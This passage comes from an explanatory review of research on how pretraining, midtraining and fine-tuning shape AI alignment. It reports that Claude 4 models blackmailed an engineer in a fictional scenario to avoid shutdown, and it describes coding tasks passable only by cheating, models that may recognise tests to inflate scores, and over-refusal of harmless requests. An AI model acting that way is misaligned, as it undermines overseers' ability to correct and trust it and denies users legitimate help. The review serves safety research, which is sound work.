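After post-training, the model whose pretraining included text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model pretrained on ordinary text, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues tentatively link this to Li and colleagues' forum experiment, in which toxic text in pretraining made toxicity easier to suppress later. Perhaps the text about misaligned AI gave the model a clearer concept of misalignment, which post-training could then act on.

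The study can't confirm this, because it measured the models' choices and not their representations. The choices are also hard to interpret before post-training. Each question was asked with its two actions in both orders, so a model that always picked the first action would score exactly 50%, and one that guessed would score about 50%. Rates of 40% to 51% could come from a model that recognises the misaligned action but has little preference, or from one that barely tells the two apart. A rate of 6% is easier to interpret, since a model can reach it only by separating the actions in some way. The researchers have released all four base models, and probing them for aligned and misaligned actions would show whether the added text made the distinction clearer.

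### How late the text can come

If pretraining shaped a model mainly by coming first, text added near the end should have less effect. Tice and colleagues tested this by adding the documents only in midtraining, roughly the last 10% of base model training, or only in a final stage that made up about 1% of the training. In the base models, adding the documents later changed the models' choices more. After post-training, the model trained on documents about aligned AI throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the final stage.

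So most of the benefit came from adding about a tenth as many tokens, late. This helps developers, who can try different documents on an existing base model. It also complicates the finding by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues that early comments improved choices in moral dilemmas more than late ones did. Their dilemmas differed from anything in the comments, whereas the documents about AI closely resembled the test questions, so early exposure may matter more for behaviour that the added text doesn't cover.

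In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents at a larger scale. One copy of a model similar to o4-mini, an older reasoning model, was trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, and a second copy on the same amount about misaligned AI. A third copy received neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

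On the two-choice questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences than in the original study. In open-ended conversations, the copy trained on documents about aligned AI and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI scored about the same on all but two tests, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither set. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

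OpenAI suggests that documents of both kinds make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that reinforcement learning can teach good behaviour from fewer examples. That would also explain the unexpected result in the original study. But the third copy was trained on no extra documents, so any additional text might have helped. OpenAI also says the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, which would improve their scores without improving their behaviour elsewhere.

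### Documents about a model's intended character

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but the scenario required the model to act on its own with software tools. The researchers concluded that where safety training left a gap, the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

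Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a similar scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of the effect of safety training therefore seems tied to the Claude character, which fits the evidence that narrow fine-tuning can activate personas from pretraining. However, an unfamiliar name also makes a prompt less like those used in safety training, so the result doesn't establish that the bad behaviour came from pretraining.

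The researchers then trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems unrelated to safety, which may be one reason the two companies got different results.

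Better post-training examples also had a large effect. Averaged across three scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on examples in which an assistant avoided the bad action in similar scenarios reduced this only to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own dilemmas worked about as well as training on a much larger set of such examples. When a model falls back on its pretraining, poor post-training examples may therefore be the cause, and a developer can sometimes correct the behaviour without changing the base model.

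Reinforcement learning can also produce broad and lasting changes. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The gains extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure.

### When later examples disagree

Documents about a model's character could be most useful when post-training examples fit more than one rule. Anthropic's *Model spec midtraining* tested this with documents that explain a model specification, a developer's account of how its model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents had explained the fine-tuned behaviour differently. Anthropic also found that training on such documents before alignment fine-tuning reduced misalignment more than fine-tuning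 alone did, with either 1,250 or 80,000 fine-tuning examples.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the limits of this effect. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can either follow a charter, which ranks crews by rules that don't mention cost, or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about either charter-following or profit-maximising dispatchers. All copies then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter's top-ranked crew was also the cheapest.

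On new voyages where the two rules conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This strongly supports the default version of the thesis, since the models learned different rules from the same examples depending on their earlier training. The effect also appeared in a model far larger than those in most controlled pretraining studies.

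The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the earlier documents. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the model trained on the charter, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the other. The 164 examples were few compared with the 190 million tokens, but they were the only ones in the fine-tuning data that showed which rule to prefer. Warstadt and colleagues found much the same in small models, where between 10 and 100 such sentences in 10,000 could decide which rule a model learned.

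This sensitivity means that a few bad examples added by accident can do harm, but it also helps a developer correct a rule learned from earlier text if the developer knows which examples to use.

Training on the contrary examples changed the model's behaviour more than its knowledge. In conversation, it could still describe the charter about as well as before, and it claimed to prefer rules over profit about as often. A related experiment used reinforcement learning on a model that reasons in writing before it answers. That model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter documents but then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Still, much of the knowledge evidently remained after the tendency to act on it had gone, and a test of choices alone would have missed this.

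Documents also only partly taught rules that no fine-tuning example demonstrated. In a version where every fine-tuning example favoured the charter, the examples covered five of its seven clauses. Training on documents about the charter before fine-tuning made the models follow the other two clauses more often. Compliance in GLM-4.5-Air rose from 19% to 53%, while a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying those two clauses. In a second setting, with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

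The effect also depended on the training method. In one Gemma 4 model that answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that leading developers may have better methods than the public ones they used.

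### The case for a pull back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim more generally that further fine-tuning tends to return an aligned model to its pretraining behaviour. They call this property elasticity and explain it in terms of data compression.

The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text. Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compressor of limited capacity that has to handle both a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset. To make room for a third dataset, it must compress the old ones slightly less well. An extra 0.01 bits per token adds 10 billion bits for a trillion tokens of pretraining text, but only 10 million bits for a billion tokens of alignment data. The total therefore grows least if the model makes room by compressing the alignment data less well.

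Under Ji and colleagues' assumptions, a model's fit to each dataset, measured by how well it compresses the data, worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring farther.

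The argument unrealistically treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together, each weighted by its size. On that assumption, alignment data a thousandth the size of the pretraining data would hardly have changed the model. Real post-training works because it comes after pretraining and uses only the alignment data, and any further training has the same advantage. The theorem gives a reason to expect models to lose what they learned from small datasets more easily, but its ratio is a poor guide to how fast real models will lose their alignment.

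In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama base models in three equal stages and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones. Training on the earlier checkpoint's answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in the closest case), so those answers were easier to fit. But the later checkpoint had already passed through the earlier one, and returning to a recent state might be easy regardless of where pretraining had started.

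In the other main experiment, the researchers first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a wanted behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the wanted behaviour began with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. After the initial drop, scores levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pretraining behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

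These results support the view that alignment can be fragile, and more training on good examples did not make it less so. They are weaker evidence that models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour, because the second round of examples directly taught the unwanted behaviour. Scores also level off once they have fallen most of the way, whatever the cause. A better test would fine-tune an aligned model on neutral text and measure whether its answers became more like the base model's or just different from before. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and proposes that examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the answers it is trained on, cause the most reversion.

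### Learning a skill before it is needed

If later training favours what a model learned in pretraining, developers could teach wanted skills during pretraining. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In one series of experiments, they pretrained a small model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained it on text about music and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. They varied how much of the music text also appeared in pretraining, from none to one full pass.

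Post-training on music continued until the models stopped improving. By then, models that had seen more of the music text in pretraining predicted it about as well as the others did, but they forgot less of it during the later chemistry training. A developer who tested the models only before the chemistry training would have considered them about equally good.

Models with early exposure had read more music text in total, so the researchers repeated the comparison with exactly one pass through it, divided between pretraining and post-training. Timing still had an effect. Models were best at music immediately after post-training when all the music text was saved for that stage, but they were best at it after the chemistry training when some of the text had been in pretraining. Earlier work that Feng and colleagues cite found that early exposure also had an immediate benefit, improving performance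 in a specialised domain compared with fine-tuning alone.

They explain this in terms of representations, by analysing a two-layer linear network in which a feature's strength is, in effect, the product of two numbers, one in each layer. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other, as in the networks that Anguita and colleagues studied. If both numbers are zero, neither can grow, so post-training can't create a feature that pretraining left at exactly zero.

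Suppose a feature is useful only for music. If pretraining includes no music text, the network never learns this feature and later has to fit music text by changing features that other tasks share. Chemistry training then changes those shared features again and erases part of the music skill. If pretraining does include music text, the network learns a separate music feature, which chemistry training doesn't change because chemistry text never activates it. A small amount of music text can be enough. In this model, if the feature has strength 50 in the music task and music makes up 2% of the pretraining mixture, its effective strength in pretraining is 1.

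A separate feature should improve selectivity as well as durability, because post-training no longer has to disturb what other tasks use. Consistent with this prediction, post-training did less damage to the models' predictions of ordinary web text when they had been trained on the new material earlier. The forum experiment was based on a closely related idea, but it involved toxicity rather than ordinary skills.

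The theory also overstates the case for a hard limit. Real networks start from random weights, so few features will be at exactly zero, and a weak feature can grow. Feng and colleagues measured prediction errors but did not look for the separate features in their trained models, and they did not test preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Developers can also reduce forgetting during post-training. Mixing in 1% of general web text helped the small models, as did dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and both added to the benefit of early exposure.

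### How harmless training can erode safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can weaken a model's refusals. Overlap between gradients would explain this, but a model has billions of weights and only a few directions matter most for safety, so one might expect the updates for mathematics to be nearly at right angles to those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that updates arranged this way can begin to overlap with the safety directions as training continues.

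For example, suppose u is progress on the new task, s is movement along a direction that affects safety, and training minimises the loss −u − κus. At the start, u and s are both 0, so changing s doesn't affect the loss and the gradient points entirely along u. As u grows, changing s can also reduce the loss. After a short time t, gradient descent has moved the model by about t along u and κt²/2 along s. If the damage to safety is s²/2, it is about κ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

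Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result as a lower bound on early damage. The bound assumes that safety depends mainly on a few sensitive directions, that the first updates nearly avoid them, and that the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards them, an effect represented by the constant κ. Checking only the first update would therefore not reveal the problem. This result also applies when gradients don't overlap, a case where the theorem by Awasthi and colleagues gives no useful bound.

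The damage that the researchers call inevitable is inevitable only if the curvature condition holds, and they found that measuring this condition would take too much computation. Their experiments tested other parts of the account. Using 100 safe answers, they estimated which weight changes would most affect a model's safe behaviour, and found that a few directions accounted for most of the effect. They then fine-tuned two models of about 2 and 3 billion parameters on seven datasets and measured how far the total weight change extended along these directions.

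When the researchers trained all the weights, this overlap mostly separated the datasets that made the models much more harmful, such as risky financial advice, from the more benign ones. One exception was a set of ordinary instructions chosen because its gradients resembled those of harmful data. The overlap also did not clearly track harmfulness when the researchers trained small LoRA adapters, which is how many customers fine-tune models. Calculating the overlap requires the finished weight change, so a developer could use it before testing a model's safety but not before training.

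If the elasticity account is right, fine-tuning should make the model more like its base model. The curvature account doesn't involve pretraining and implies only that the model will move away from its aligned state, in whatever direction the new task bends the path. Loss of refusals fits both accounts, since a base model also complies with most harmful requests. To separate them, researchers would need to test a safety behaviour that would change differently if the model were returning to its base state than if the behaviour were simply breaking down.

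### Durable but poorly targeted

A tendency that survives every later stage of training may still apply in the wrong situations. Among Lu and colleagues' models, the copy that kept more of its refusals of harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. Durability can make this problem worse, because a mistake that persists through further training is harder to correct.

The questions in *Alignment Pretraining* always offered one aligned and one misaligned action, so they can't show whether the model rejects an action only when it is inappropriate. A model might learn to reject any action in which an AI copies itself, for example, and still score perfectly. Testing for this would require questions in which the same action is appropriate, such as an AI backing itself up because an authorised engineer asked it to. Tice and colleagues also found that the tendency to choose aligned actions lasted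 through general post-training, but that documents about aligned AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment from narrow training on harmful examples.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports experiments in which Qwen and Llama models were fine-tuned on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, then tested in another context where the same behaviour was wrong. In tests on gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. In tests on privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Checking each training example for harm would not have revealed the problem.
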